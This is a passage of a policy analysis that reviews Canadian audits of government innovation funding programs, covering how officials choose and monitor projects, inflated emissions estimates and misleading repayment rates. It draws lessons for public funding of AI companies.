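A follow-up like this is weaker evidence than an audit. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada explains that its staff mainly checked whether managers' own accounts were reasonable and did not search exhaustively for evidence that contradicted those accounts.

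The 2001 chapter also contains new audits of 12 programs in nine departments and agencies. Auditors often found project assessments incomplete, while monitoring ranged from satisfactory to poor, so monitoring was not clearly weaker than assessment in these programs. In the Agri-Food Trade Program, which helped the food industry find markets, monitoring was adequate, but the auditors could not tell whether officials had properly considered the recipients' need for funding. The program had unusually firm payment rules. It required an independent audit before paying claims and held back 10 percent of the final claim until it received a final report.

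### Technology Partnerships Canada and the limits of a clean audit

Audit findings at Industry Canada were better by 2003. In the department's *Audit of Technology Partnerships Canada* (2003), internal auditors concluded that the program's controls over choosing, approving, paying for and reviewing projects generally worked. They found no impropriety in the transactions they tested and no significant breaches by recipients. Their main criticism was that a number of files were incomplete, especially on due diligence, so officials might be unable to show why they had funded a project.

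Technology Partnerships Canada also worked with the Industrial Research Assistance Program to support smaller companies. The auditors wanted the technical advisers in this joint work to have more business experience, because an adviser without it could overlook serious financial problems. Officials who review AI projects will need both technical and business knowledge, and few people have both.

The auditors also found that the program's rules limited its administrative costs to 3 percent of its funding, and that key positions were unfilled as a result. For the tumor-detection company's $15 million contribution, 3 percent is $450,000. Spread over the 22 years of the file, that is only about $20,000 a year for the initial assessment, site visits, review of claims and all other administration.

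In 2005 the government acknowledged that some companies had breached their agreements with Technology Partnerships Canada by paying consultants fees that depended on winning the money. The 2003 auditors could have missed this without being careless, because a private deal between a company and a lobbyist would not normally appear in the government's file. Someone would have to check the company's own books to find it. The Strategic Innovation Fund now has a team that audits recipients' costs and revenues, and it also does lobbyist audits.

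Officials who fund AI companies face a similar problem with test results. A company's file contains only the results it chose or had to submit, so an auditor can find the file complete without knowing what the company left out.

### Aerospace reports that nobody requested

The Strategic Aerospace and Defence Initiative, which began in 2007, made repayable contributions to aerospace, defense, space and security companies for research and development. By April 2012 it had 25 agreements with 22 companies, worth $825 million. Industry Canada had also agreed to contribute $350 million to Bombardier's CSeries aircraft. The Auditor General's staff examined both in 2012, and the Standing Committee on Public Accounts held a hearing on the results in 2013.

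Before signing agreements, officials did a good job of reviewing whether each project was eligible and feasible, and whether the company could deliver the benefits it proposed. They also verified the aerospace companies' claims and met their own deadlines for processing them. But until 2010 they did not request the annual performance reports that the agreements required. Companies did provide the progress reports due during the work, but those for the CSeries contained little about outcomes and benefits.

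Industry Canada also finished a review of how the aerospace initiative was working about two years late, cancelled an interim evaluation of its results, and planned to evaluate the CSeries contribution only after paying out all the money. Marta Morgan, the associate deputy minister, said that companies had spent more slowly than expected after the recession, so an early CSeries review would have had too little to examine. The committee accepted that some delay could be prudent, but noted that managers can use an evaluation to improve a program only if it arrives before the money is spent. By the time of the hearing, Industry Canada had started collecting better information and published a report on the aerospace program's results.

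The 2012 auditors also checked whether companies repaid money from two older programs on time. They sampled 41 contributions from Technology Partnerships Canada and 10 from the Defence Industry Productivity Program. Companies made 61 percent of the repayments on time in the first group and 80 percent in the second. Officials took appropriate steps to collect the rest.

Internal auditors looked at the aerospace initiative again in 2016. ISED's *Audit of the Strategic Aerospace and Defence Initiative* (2017) tested procedures on paper and did not test files. The auditors interviewed nine staff members and had staff walk them through three processes. They thought the framework was strong, but found that officials collected information about risk and did not use it to decide which projects to monitor.

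Officials rated each application on six risks: the company's management, finances, and ability to comply with the agreement, and the project's market, technology, and financing. They combined these into an overall rating, but used it only to set the repayment terms. They decided how often to review a project based on its compliance rating and the size of the contribution. A company with very uncertain technology but a good compliance rating could therefore get just one review a year.

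All six ratings concern delivery risk or the applicant's business. Officers had to update them every year, but doing so did not require them to look for harm to the public.

The auditors thought officials were asking some companies for too much reporting. Every company had to send an equally detailed progress report with each claim, whatever the company's risk, and staff spent a significant part of their time reading these reports. The auditors recommended matching the reports, the reviews and the checking of claims to each company's risk. ISED agreed and treated all three recommendations as closed by June 2017.

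### The Strategic Innovation Fund

ISED's 2021 audit of the Strategic Innovation Fund is the most useful of the Canadian audits because the auditors tested files from nearly every stage of a project. The audit covered October 2017 to September 2019. The fund had taken over 163 projects from the aerospace initiative and six other programs, and the auditors used projects from these older programs to test the repayment phase.

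| Stage | What the auditors tested | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of interest | 140 statements | An assessment on file for every one |
| Due diligence before signing | All 55 approved applications | Complete and documented in every case |
| Verifying costs | All 168 approved claims | The fund paid only eligible costs |
| Invoice sheet | The same 168 claims | Not completed for 47 |
| Calculating progress | The same 168 claims | Inconsistent for 10 |
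| Reassessing risk | The same 168 claims | Incomplete or inconsistent for 85 |
| Repayment (older programs) | 39 of 139 projects | Staff followed the process for contacting companies and chasing late payments |
| Recovering money after a default | 23 files | Staff departed from the standard process in 13 because the companies' situations were complex |

Project selection looks very strong here. For the fund's own projects, the weakest result was on reassessing risk, which officers did inadequately in just over half the claims.

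Two officers review each claim. One verifies the costs, while an investment officer reads the company's progress report and has to assess whether the project has become riskier. Suppose the tumor-detection company loses one of its two partner hospitals in the second year and decides to train its system on scans from the other hospital alone. Its salaries and computing bills would still be eligible, so the officer verifying costs would be right to approve them. But the system might now work badly on patients elsewhere. The investment officer could notice this when assessing the risk and ask what the company planned to do about it.

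ISED's auditors rated the weakness in risk management a medium risk, and rated the missing invoice sheets a low risk because the information was elsewhere in the claims. They reported no project that went wrong because an officer skipped an assessment. Some officers may have considered the risks without recording them, as Moyer said of his own staff in 1999.

The fund could not easily spot a problem that was growing across several projects. Staff raised risks with managers case by case, as issues came up, and the fund had not defined how risky a project had to become before an officer should report it.

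In the repayment phase, officials relied on companies to report problems. They had few tools for assessing risk at this stage and did not combine what they learned about different projects. Companies have a reason to report problems when they want easier repayment terms, but less reason when they are missing job targets or have found a fault in their product.

The auditors saw little evidence of how the fund handles failure because its projects were still new. Only one of the 55 had breached a commitment. The company and the government ended that agreement by mutual consent, and the company made a repayment.

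ISED agreed to fix the problems by July 2021. But auditors had already recommended in 2016 that officials formally consider risk when checking claims in the aerospace initiative. Closing that recommendation in 2017 did not ensure that officers in the successor program would assess risk consistently.

### The agencies that now distribute AI money

*Internal Audit of the Management Control Framework Over Monitoring of and Reporting* (2025) found similar trouble at FedNor, which delivers the Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative in Northern Ontario, and at Prairies Economic Development Canada (PrairiesCan), the agency for the three Prairie provinces. The audit came from the Office of the Comptroller General, which oversees internal audit and financial management across the federal government. It covered the two agencies' contribution programs in general rather than AI in particular. Together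 they paid out more than $420 million in 2023–24, most of it from PrairiesCan.

Both agencies assessed the risk of each project and used the result to decide how closely to monitor it. But every contribution agreement had the same monitoring requirements, however risky the project. The agencies also asked all recipients for the same level of assurance about their reports, so a risky company did not, for instance, have to get an independent auditor to confirm its figures.

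At the start of each project, FedNor made a monitoring plan that matched the project's risk, but it did not always update the plan every year as its rules required. PrairiesCan updated its risk assessments but did not always act on them. When officers raised one project's risk from low to medium, nobody adjusted the monitoring. PrairiesCan sometimes did more checking than its framework required, and sometimes less.

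Both agencies had incomplete monitoring plans that nobody had reviewed or approved. Some recipients missed reporting deadlines or did not submit financial statements, and the agencies paid them anyway. PrairiesCan also made some payments on incomplete claim packages, although its officers documented their reasons for paying in advance.

The agencies also rarely used monitoring results to guide decisions, and did not regularly report them to senior managers. In a new program like the AI initiative, if several first-round companies struggled with the same problem, such as AI tools that performed worse in daily use than in the demonstration, the people choosing second-round projects might never hear of it.

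Both agencies agreed with the findings and promised to act on the recommendations. These included updating FedNor's risk assessments at least once a year and regularly reporting monitoring results to senior managers.

### Why officials watch projects less closely than they choose them

Officials have more chances to make mistakes in monitoring because they assess an application once but review claims every quarter for years. Suppose an officer completes each check properly 95 percent of the time. A project with one initial assessment and 16 quarterly claims then has a 5 percent chance of a faulty assessment and a 56 percent chance of at least one faulty claim review. So an auditor who asks whether a project's whole file is in order will find more problems after the agreement than before it, even if officers are equally careful throughout. But this does not explain the Strategic Innovation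 Fund's results, which compare individual checks. Officers there completed every due diligence file but properly completed the risk assessment for only about half of the claims.

A better explanation is that only some checks can delay funding. A project without a due diligence file can't go to the committee, and the company, the minister's office and the officer's managers will all want to know why. Similarly, under Canada's Financial Administration Act, an officer must certify that a recipient is entitled to a payment before the government makes it, and auditors found that the fund had verified the costs in all 168 claims. No comparable rule stops a payment when the officer has not reassessed the project's risk.

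Officials also have reasons to favor speed. Applicants complain about slow decisions and late payments, and agencies set themselves deadlines for both. The aerospace initiative had six months to process most applications. One program had neglected to request annual reports for years, but in 2012 its officials were meeting their deadlines for claims. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Human Resources Development Canada Grants and Contributions* (2000) describes an extreme case at the federal employment department, which emphasized "service more than control". A House of Commons committee heard that the department's own auditors had found its monitoring inadequate in 1991 and still neglected in 1994, even for large and complex projects.

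A monitoring officer who reports that a project is failing is questioning a decision that a minister has approved and perhaps announced. Stopping payments may put the company out of business and end any chance of repayment, while amending the agreement means more work and can look like rewarding failure. None of the audits measured how much this discourages officers from reporting problems, but it probably has some effect.

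Staffing is part of the problem, though auditors have disagreed about how much. Technology Partnerships Canada left key jobs empty because of its cap on costs. At FedNor, where experienced staff explained the work to new colleagues, some employees were confused about who was responsible for monitoring. PrairiesCan's program officers and payment officers had overlapping duties. In contrast, *Management of Transfer Payment Programs*, an internal audit at Industry Canada, praised the department's due diligence and judged that program staff had the training and time to assess applications properly, but it also found that staff were late in reviewing smaller projects after approval.

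The length of the agreements makes all of this worse. If officers stay in a job for about four years, a 22-year agreement passes through five or six of them, each relying on what the last one wrote down. Whole portfolios also move between offices. In 2001 Technology Partnerships Canada had another unit of Industry Canada monitor its agreements during repayment. In 2016 ISED moved about 255 files in the repayment phase back to the office that ran the programs. By the 2021 audit, a separate directorate was again responsible. The repeated moves can't have helped anyone get to know the companies. Each arrangement has its logic, though, since collection specialists may be better at recovering money and program staff know the projects.

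Auditors in the United States found monitoring problems like those in Canada, as well as flaws in how projects were selected. The US Energy Department guarantees loans for energy projects, and its best-known failure was Solyndra, a solar panel maker that went bankrupt in 2011, two years after receiving a US$535 million loan guarantee. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in 2012 that the department had skipped some of its own review steps before committing to guarantees. In 2014 it reported that the department had not fully developed its policies for monitoring loans or followed them consistently, partly because the loan office was still building up its staff and systems. So the prospect of large losses did not by itself lead officials to monitor well.

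In 2024 Canada's Auditor General found that Sustainable Development Technology Canada, a federally funded foundation that supported clean technology, had given money to ineligible projects. But some programs may now check projects more than they need to before funding them. Jeff Watson, a Conservative MP, said at a hearing recorded on openparliament.ca that the Auditor General's report on support for the car industry had described the due diligence as perhaps too exhaustive.

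Moving some of that effort to later years would suit AI projects particularly well, because officials can learn much more about a system once a working version exists. The Strategic Innovation Fund already makes riskier companies meet conditions before it pays their claims. It could make the tumor-detection company's next payment depend on its system's error rates for different groups of patients, which would probably get more attention than another entry on a risk form. But PrairiesCan's record suggests that such conditions protect the public only if officials refuse to pay when a company has not met them.

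## How accurate were the public benefits that funded companies promised?

Officials can tie a company's next payment to its results only if they can measure those results. Most public benefits are hard to measure, but greenhouse gas reductions have a unit, the tonne, and international rules for counting it. In 2024 the Auditor General's office published audits of two Canadian funds that paid companies to help cut emissions. In one, many of the companies' estimates fell by about half after approval. In the other, officials often did not know how much the projects would achieve. Neither fund was for AI, but AI companies promise benefits that are harder to measure than emissions cuts.

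### The clean technology foundation

Sustainable Development Technology Canada was a non-profit foundation that the federal government created in 2001 to help companies develop and demonstrate clean technologies. It paid about a third of a typical project's costs, according to ISED's *Evaluation of the Sustainable Development Technology Fund* (2025), and did not require repayment. Companies had to estimate how much their technology would help the environment, and the foundation's board had to choose the projects with the greatest merit.

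The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Sustainable Development Technology Canada* (2024) examined 58 projects that the foundation's board had approved between March 2017 and December 2023. Sixteen had appeared in allegations that Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada received about the foundation, and the other 42 were a representative sample. Ten of the 58 were ineligible, and the board had approved $59 million for them. Six of the ten came from the allegations, so the overall share overstates how often the board approved ineligible projects. In the representative sample, four of 42 were ineligible, and the auditors estimated that about one in ten of the projects they had not examined were too.

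Some of the ineligible projects did not develop or demonstrate a new technology, and others promised unreasonable environmental benefits. The auditors relied on the foundation's files, in which some outside reviewers had already raised these doubts, and did not assess the technologies themselves. The foundation replied that the files did not fully capture its committee's discussions, much as Canadian Heritage defended its empty files in 1999. But Raymond Chabot Grant Thornton's *Sustainable Development Technology Canada (SDTC) fact-finding exercise report*, which ISED commissioned from the consulting firm after the allegations, casts some doubt on that reply, because every committee and board decision the consultants reviewed was a unanimous approval, with no evidence of disagreement.

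All 58 proposals included an estimate of environmental benefits. The auditors thought five were unreasonably high, so they also checked how the estimates changed over time. Outside experts had reassessed the benefits of the 18 completed projects in the sample. For 12 of them, the expected greenhouse gas reductions were, on average, half of what the foundation's committee had seen before approving the project.

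Both numbers are forecasts, and the auditors did not measure the actual tonnes. A technology that has just finished its demonstration may need another ten years to reach many customers. The later forecast is probably more accurate because the experts could see how the finished prototype worked, but it may still be too high.

The comparison also leaves out projects that failed. Of the 226 larger projects that the board approved in this period, 51 were complete, 138 were ongoing, and the foundation had cancelled or terminated 37. If every project promised the same number of tonnes, those 37 deliver nothing, a third of the completed projects deliver everything, and the rest deliver half, then the 88 projects that have ended would deliver about 39 percent of what they promised. This is a rough guess, and the ongoing projects may do better, but it shows how much a comparison of completed projects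 can overstate a program's results.

### Reviewers, conflicts of interest and the closure

The foundation hired two outside experts to review each proposal, one on the technology and one on the business. Together they spent about 36 hours on each proposal, and the foundation's staff spent about 200. The auditors found that the foundation had not given the reviewers the eligibility criteria from its agreements with the government. The foundation disputed this and said that the reviewers' templates contained the criteria.

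Staff were free to reject applications that the outside reviewers had recommended, and they rejected nine. But they turned down some projects because of particular risks and put forward others with the same risks. The foundation had no clear guidance on how to apply the criteria or which ones mattered most, so a company's chances may have depended partly on which staff member handled its application.

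Some directors who approved the money had ties to the companies receiving it. The auditors found 90 cases, involving nearly $76 million in funding, in which the foundation's records showed that people had not followed its conflict-of-interest policies. In 63 cases, directors voted on pandemic relief payments for the foundation's whole portfolio although they had previously declared a conflict. The foundation said that better records would have removed at least 41 of the 90 cases, and that directors had properly declared conflicts and stepped aside 96 times. Only two of the projects involved were ineligible, and the auditors could not determine whether the other decisions would have gone differently.

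Conflicts of interest were hard to avoid because the law required the foundation to seek directors who worked on clean technology. An AI program that wants knowledgeable judges will have the same problem, since people who understand Canadian AI companies often advise them or invest in them.

In June 2024, on the day the audit was released, the government announced that it would close the foundation. Lowey (2026) reports in *Trouble-plagued Sustainable Development Technology Corporation is now officially history* that the National Research Council, a federal research agency, had taken over the foundation's 167 funding agreements by March 2025. The ethics commissioner found that a former chair of the board had broken conflict-of-interest rules, and the federal police confirmed in October 2025 that they were investigating. According to the Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne announces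 a new governance framework for cleantech funding* (2024), the government planned to move the work again, into a new Canada Innovation Corporation, by 2026–27. ISED, the federal innovation department, would not tell Lowey whether it still planned to do so.

Companies that had done nothing wrong lost a source of funding. The successor program has far less money to offer and has told at least one company that it has none left until March 2027, according to The Logic.

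### The Net Zero Accelerator

The Net Zero Accelerator is an $8 billion initiative within the Strategic Innovation Fund. ISED divides it into three "pillars". The first helps large emitters, such as steel mills, cut their emissions. The second helps other established industries adapt, and the third supports clean technology and battery manufacturing.

The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Strategic Innovation Fund's Net Zero Accelerator Initiative* (2024) reports that Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada had signed 17 agreements worth $3.2 billion by September 2023, but only five of the companies had signed a commitment to cut emissions by a specific amount. Their commitments added up to 6.2 million tonnes in 2030, less than 1 percent of Canada's total emissions.

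The five companies were to receive $886 million, or $143 for each tonne. When the auditors divided the money for all 17 agreements by the same 6.2 megatonnes, the cost rose to $523 per tonne. Neither figure can be compared directly with Canada's carbon price, which was $80 per tonne in 2024, because both count only the cuts due in a single year. If a new furnace keeps cutting emissions for 20 years, the $143 falls to about $7 per tonne over its life. The $523 figure is also too high because it counts no cuts from the other 12 projects. The auditors said they could not calculate a meaningful cost per tonne for the whole initiative because ISED's data were not good enough.

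Even the expected tonnes depend on whom one asks:

| Expected reduction in 2030 | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2 megatonnes | Auditors | Amounts that five companies signed for |
| 11.2 megatonnes | ISED | ISED's own estimates for the signed projects |
| 19–20 megatonnes | Environment and Climate Change Canada | The initiative as a whole |

### From numbers to descriptions

At first, ISED tried to estimate how many tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions every project would save, including effects on suppliers and customers. Officials based each estimate on a workbook that the company filled in. The Greenhouse Gas Impact Working Group, made up of experts from several departments, then reviewed the estimate.

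Officials can estimate emissions cuts fairly well for a steel mill that will burn less coal, but badly for a battery factory, which cuts emissions only if carmakers use the batteries, drivers buy those cars instead of gasoline ones, and the cars run on clean electricity. If an official's guess about each of these three steps could be 30 percent too high or too low, the final estimate could range from about a third of the best guess to more than twice the best guess.

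In spring 2022 ISED therefore added a qualitative method for projects whose effects would be indirect or come after 2030. Officials described how such a project would help reduce emissions instead of estimating the reduction in tonnes. The change was reasonable, since a precise number for the battery factory would have been misleading. But ISED did not reassess similar projects that already had numbers, and officials told the auditors that they did not have enough staff to do so. Some projects therefore kept estimates that ISED would no longer have made, and the department went on using them to report its progress.

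ISED's internal tracking tool also contained an error. When the auditors asked for a project-by-project breakdown of the second and third pillars, the reductions added up to 2.2 megatonnes less than the total ISED had been using for the same projects. The difference is more than a third of all the reductions that companies had committed to in signed agreements.

The auditors also found a risk of double counting. ISED allowed both the maker and the installer of carbon capture equipment to claim credit for the same emissions cut, so its tool could show a saving of one million tonnes as two million. ISED said it dealt with this by collecting information and checking each estimate.

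The auditors found inconsistencies in four of the six signed projects that the expert group had reviewed. For one new factory, officials left out the emissions from building the plant and a pipeline for captured carbon dioxide. Several other estimates largely ignored emissions from producing raw materials. The expert group sometimes lacked time for a full check because senior officials and others wanted the work done faster. Consultants could not always verify a company's figures because the data were confidential or there was nothing to compare them with.

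### ISED's defense

ISED agreed with four of the auditors' seven recommendations and partially agreed with the other three. It said that its estimates followed international standards and that it chose conservative figures when it had to use judgment. It added that 25 to 30 government experts and five outside ones took part in the reviews and raised no fundamental objection to the method, and that estimating future reductions is inherently uncertain. Jerry DeMarco, who leads environmental audits in the Auditor General's office as Commissioner of the Environment and Sustainable Development, told a House of Commons committee that the department's responses were vague (DeMarco 2024, *Strategic Innovation Fund's Net Zero Accelerator Initiative*).

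In its briefing notes for the same hearing, *Appearance before the Standing Committee on Environment and Sustainable Development* (2024), ISED went further and called the audit's findings "selective and partial" because they concentrated on the 2030 target, while half of the money was for longer-term projects. This is a fair objection to the $523 figure, but it does not address the findings about double counting or outdated estimates, which would matter whatever the deadline.

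Companies also promised to create or maintain 36,067 jobs in return for close to $5 billion, or about $139,000 per job. The job count is a less precise measure of benefit than it looks, because a "maintained" job is a benefit only if the worker would otherwise have lost it, and payroll records can't show that.

At the hearing, recorded in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #137 for Environment and Sustainable Development*, associate deputy minister Francis Bilodeau said that signed projects should save about 11.2 megatonnes and that others under review could add up to 10 more. Environment and Climate Change Canada expects 19 to 20 megatonnes, which would require roughly 80 to 90 percent of those additional tonnes. Dan Mazier, a Conservative MP, asked how many tonnes would come directly from a $700 million contribution to PowerCo, Volkswagen's battery company. Bilodeau replied that battery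 projects were meant to build the technologies of the future. The government had not yet paid any of the $700 million.

Five days later the commissioner told the committee that he had not seen evidence for the gap between about six "bankable" megatonnes and the 19 to 20. He accepted that officials might not be able to estimate exact reductions for a project like PowerCo's, but wanted them to publish at least some evaluation of what the public would get. According to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Environment and Sustainable Development's *Evidence Number 138* (2024), the government had kept the initiative's emissions target secret as a cabinet confidence, so outsiders could not compare the results with the goal.

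Even the signed commitments may prove optimistic. The steelmakers Algoma and ArcelorMittal Dofasco are probably the two large emitters, unnamed by the auditors, behind 5.9 of the 6.2 million tonnes. ISED expected those two companies to cut their emissions by more than 6 million tonnes a year by 2030. According to the Government of Canada's *Important milestone for ArcelorMittal Dofasco project that is creating good jobs* (2022), the two projects were supposed to deliver over a third of the reductions that heavy industry needed for the 2030 target.

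Dofasco was to stop using coal by 2028. CBC News' *Hamilton steel giant refuses to tell public when $2-billion decarbonization plan will happen* (2026) reports that a company representative told a community meeting in January 2026 that it would be "irresponsible" to share information that the work would finish in 2050. Environmental Defence (2026), a campaign group, called the plan vague and delayed. If the mill still burns coal in 2030, a large part of the benefit in the estimate the auditors considered most credible will not arrive on time. ISED says that its agreements impose consequences on companies that miss minimum thresholds, so Dofasco's case may show whether the department is willing to use them.

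### Two audits of one fund

ISED's internal auditors gave the parent fund a much better review in 2021. They checked whether officials completed the assessments, while the Auditor General's staff asked whether the estimates in those assessments were accurate.

The findings differ partly because the internal audit covered a period before the Net Zero Accelerator existed. The initiative did not always meet even the simpler test, since three companies signed agreements before officials had finished their due diligence. ISED said it had moved some projects ahead in exceptional situations to avoid losing them. Where emissions were a key consideration, it withheld reimbursement until it had finished checking them.

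Sustainable Development Technology Canada had also received mixed reviews. In 2017 the environment commissioner recommended that it challenge companies' environmental estimates more firmly. A year later, an ISED evaluation found that it had a substantial process for challenging them. ISED's 2025 evaluation of its fund examined only whether Canada needed such a fund. The evaluation drew partly on interviews with recipients and people who ran the program, and the evaluators warned that their findings "may be positively biased".

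### Why estimates tend to be too high

The foundation said that large increases and decreases are normal when forecasting the effects of a new technology 10 to 15 years ahead. If that were the whole explanation, estimates would rise about as often as they fall. Estimates fell for 12 of the 18 projects. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least 12 would fall about one time in eight, so these results do not rule out the foundation's explanation. The auditors did not report what happened to the other six estimates, some of which may have risen.

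But most of the other errors that auditors reported were overstatements. They thought that five of the foundation's estimates were too high and reported none that were too low. ISED's tracking tool overstated its total, and double counting can only inflate a total. In an audit of 20 federal climate measures, the Office of the Auditor General of Canada (2024) found that departments' estimates were "often overly optimistic". Auditors probably look harder for overestimates than for underestimates, which may explain some of this pattern but seems unlikely to explain all of it.

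The obvious cause of overestimates is that applicants write the first estimate and gain from a high one. A company that promises to cut emissions by 200,000 tonnes looks better than a rival that promises 100,000. It usually risks little by being wrong, since 12 of the 17 Net Zero Accelerator companies had not signed a commitment to any specific amount.

Funded companies' estimates would be too high on average even if every applicant were honest, because officials favor projects with high estimates. Suppose that 100 companies each have a project that will save 100,000 tonnes. Half of them guess 50,000 and the other half guess 150,000, so the average guess is right. If officials fund the 50 projects with the highest estimates, each funded company will deliver a third less than the 150,000 tonnes it promised, although nobody exaggerated. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it gets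 worse when estimates are less certain and officials can fund fewer projects.

Applicants also tend to describe the benefits they expect if the project succeeds. If a technology would save 200,000 tonnes a year but has only a 40 percent chance of reaching the market, the expected saving is 80,000 tonnes a year. A company seeking money has little reason to discount its estimate for the chance of failure. Officials could do this themselves, using their ratings of technical and market risk.

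All of this applies at least as strongly to AI companies. A startup that expects its software to transform hospitals is uncertain about its technology, customers and competitors, and it has a strong incentive to sound confident.

### What can officials count when they fund AI?

Officials who estimated emissions made the mistakes described above even though they had a unit for adding up different gases by their warming effect. They also had two accounting standards, the Greenhouse Gas Protocol for Project Accounting and one from the International Organization for Standardization, and an expert group that could tell a company its numbers were wrong.

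Officials who fund AI have less to work with. Some of the usual benefits have a unit, but none has an agreed method for working out how much a single project contributed:

| Benefit | Unit | What makes it hard to count |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Full-time jobs | A payroll shows whom a company employs, but not which jobs would have existed anyway or disappeared elsewhere |
| Productivity | Output per hour worked | Statistical agencies measure it for whole industries; in a single firm, many other things change at the same time |
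| Sovereignty | None | Officials can count the computing power located in Canada, but this does not show whether Canada could manage without foreign suppliers |
| Research value | None | Papers and patents are easy to count, but a few of them matter far more than the rest |

AI programs also don't seem to have a counterpart to the greenhouse gas group. The closest are the AI advisory panels that ISED may consult about the AI Compute Access Fund, but AI researchers might be the wrong people to check a claim about jobs, because that calls for a labor economist.

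The target of up to 250,000 new jobs in Canada's 2026 AI strategy shows how hard it is to check promised public benefits. Because of the words "up to", almost any smaller number would be consistent with the target. The 250,000 jobs are also a little over 1 percent of Canada's roughly 21 million workers, and employment can change by that much within a couple of years for reasons unrelated to AI. An auditor in 2031 could count the people in jobs that involve AI, but that count would not show how many of them would otherwise be unemployed.

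The cost per job is also suspiciously low, at about $9,200 for the strategy's $2.3 billion, compared with $150,000 per promised job at the tumor-detection company. The government is probably counting jobs that would come mostly from businesses adopting AI with their own money. That may be a sensible forecast for the economy, but it is little help in judging what the $2.3 billion will achieve. The same applies to the target of a 3 percent rise in GDP, which is more than $90 billion a year in an economy of a little over $3 trillion.

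Productivity gains can also reduce jobs. Suppose ten radiologists at a hospital read 100,000 scans a year, and the tumor detector lets eight do the same work. If the hospital cuts the other two jobs, productivity rises by 25 percent. If 50 hospitals do the same, they cut 100 jobs, as many as the company promised to create. An official could truthfully record the company's 100 new jobs and the hospitals' productivity gain, and the file would omit the 100 lost jobs. Hospitals might instead keep all ten radiologists and shorten their waiting lists, a benefit that neither figure measures.

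Officials can judge narrower claims much better. Suppose that among 10,000 scans with 100 tumors, radiologists find 85 working alone and 90 with an AI detector. The benefit is five extra tumors found for every 10,000 scans. A company could truthfully say that its system "finds 90 percent of tumors", but an official who counted all 90 as the benefit would overstate it eighteenfold. Measuring the difference requires testing radiologists with and without the system on scans for which the right answers are known.

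AI is easier to assess than clean technology in this respect, because a working AI system can often be tested within months, while officials may have to wait 10 to 15 years to learn how many tonnes of emissions a new industrial process saves. The test wouldn't show how hospitals will use the system or whether patients will live longer, but it would give officials one reliable figure. They could write that figure into the funding agreement, along with the method and date for measuring it again.

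Sustainable Development Technology Canada did better than ISED at estimating benefits. It made an estimate before approving a project, then paid outside experts to make two more as the project progressed. Without those later estimates, auditors could not have found that the promised reductions had shrunk by half. An AI program would have to set aside money for repeat estimates from the start, since ISED's officials, with $8 billion to distribute, could not find the staff to do them afterward.

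## What do repayment rates say about officials' judgment?

Officials rarely check whether a company delivered the benefits it promised, but they do track the money it repays. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada regularly published what each company had received from Technology Partnerships Canada and, where the company allowed it, what it had repaid. The program, which signed its agreements between 1996 and 2006, had paid out $3.17 billion and collected $1.54 billion by the 2017–18 fiscal year, a repayment rate of about 49 percent.

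The 49 percent repayment rate is a poor measure of how well officials picked projects, because it would have been very different in another year, under other contracts or without one particular company.

### The same program at 3 percent and at 49 percent

The Canadian Taxpayers Federation, an advocacy group that opposes business subsidies, obtained the program's early totals through access-to-information requests. Its federal director, Robinson (2002), called the 2.58 percent repayment rate "paltry" in *Peeling Back the Onion*. An opposition MP raised the figure in the House of Commons that month, according to openparliament.ca. Later totals come from the Industrial Technologies Office's *TPC Status Report* (2009), the Standing Committee on Public Accounts and ISED.

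| Date | Paid out | Repaid | Repayment rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1997 | $148 million | $11,516 | 0.01% | Robinson |
| December 2001 | $948 million | $24.5 million | 2.6% | Robinson |
| May 2009 | $2.9 billion | $468 million | 16% | Industrial Technologies Office |
| 2012 | $3.1 billion | $767 million | 25% | Standing Committee on Public Accounts |
| 2017–18 | $3.17 billion | $1.54 billion | 49% | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada |

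Robinson's number was right, but it was almost useless as evidence about the projects. A typical company spent two to five years on research and then repaid over five to 20 years. Suppose a program pays out the same amount every year, and each year's money comes back in full in 16 equal instalments starting five years later. At the end of its sixth year, the program has received one instalment on a sixth of its money, so its repayment rate is about 1 percent. Technology Partnerships Canada was in its sixth year in December 2001, and its repayment rate was higher than that of this hypothetical program, which would eventually recover every dollar.

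The Canadian Taxpayers Federation's *A Summary of all Repayable Funding by Program* contains an example of the same effect. By 2005, companies had repaid 48 percent of the money authorized under FedNor's original program, 5.5 percent under its successor and 1.7 percent under an extension of the successor. FedNor's officers probably did not become so much worse at choosing companies that this would explain the difference.

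In 2012, officials forecast another $1.5 billion in repayments from Technology Partnerships Canada over ten years, which would bring the repayment rate to about 73 percent. About half of the $1.5 billion arrived in roughly the first five years, so repayments were more or less on track. But the expected date of the last repayment had slipped from 2032 to 2035, and Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada lists no status report after May 2018.

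The older Defence Industry Productivity Program had recovered $607 million of $2 billion by 2012 and was forecast to recover another $299 million, which would bring its repayment rate to about 45 percent. The Fraser Institute's *Industry Canada loses $5B; Access request finds $7.4B lent, just $2.1B repaid* puts the rate across all of Industry Canada's programs at 28.8 percent for 1982 to 2012. That figure includes both contributions that were 30 years old and some that companies had only just received.

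### Four companies received half of the money

Pratt & Whitney Canada, an aircraft engine maker, received $1.04 billion from Technology Partnerships Canada and had repaid $651 million by 2017–18. Without the company, the program's repayment rate would have been about 42 percent. In May 2009 Pratt & Whitney had repaid only $94 million, and the program's largest investment would have looked disappointing. The company's repayments after that date made up just over half of everything the program collected between the two reports.

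| Company | Received | Repaid | Share repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pratt & Whitney Canada | $1,040 million | $651 million | 63% |
| CAE (flight simulators) | $301 million | $117 million | 39% |
| Bombardier (aircraft) | $140 million | $186 million | 134% |
| Honeywell (aircraft parts) | $111 million | $38 million | 34% |
| Sandvine (network software) | $9.5 million | $13.9 million | 147% |
| D-Wave Systems (quantum computers) | $7.2 million | $2.5 million | 35% |
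| Hydrogenics (hydrogen equipment) | $6.8 million | $25,000 | 0.4% |

Among the 119 companies with a published repayment figure, 18 had returned at least as much as they received. Another 36 had returned less than a tenth, including 12 that had returned nothing. But those 36 were mostly small. Full repayment by all of them would have raised the program's rate from 49 percent to about 55 percent, while full repayment by Pratt & Whitney alone would have raised it to 61 percent.

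The overall repayment rate barely reflects the dozens of separate judgments officials made about small technology companies, a group that would include most AI startups. Funding is concentrated beyond this program too. IISD's *Study criticizes Industry Canada's subsidy programs* describes research by the taxpayers' federation, which found that 50 recipients received a third of all the money Industry Canada authorized.

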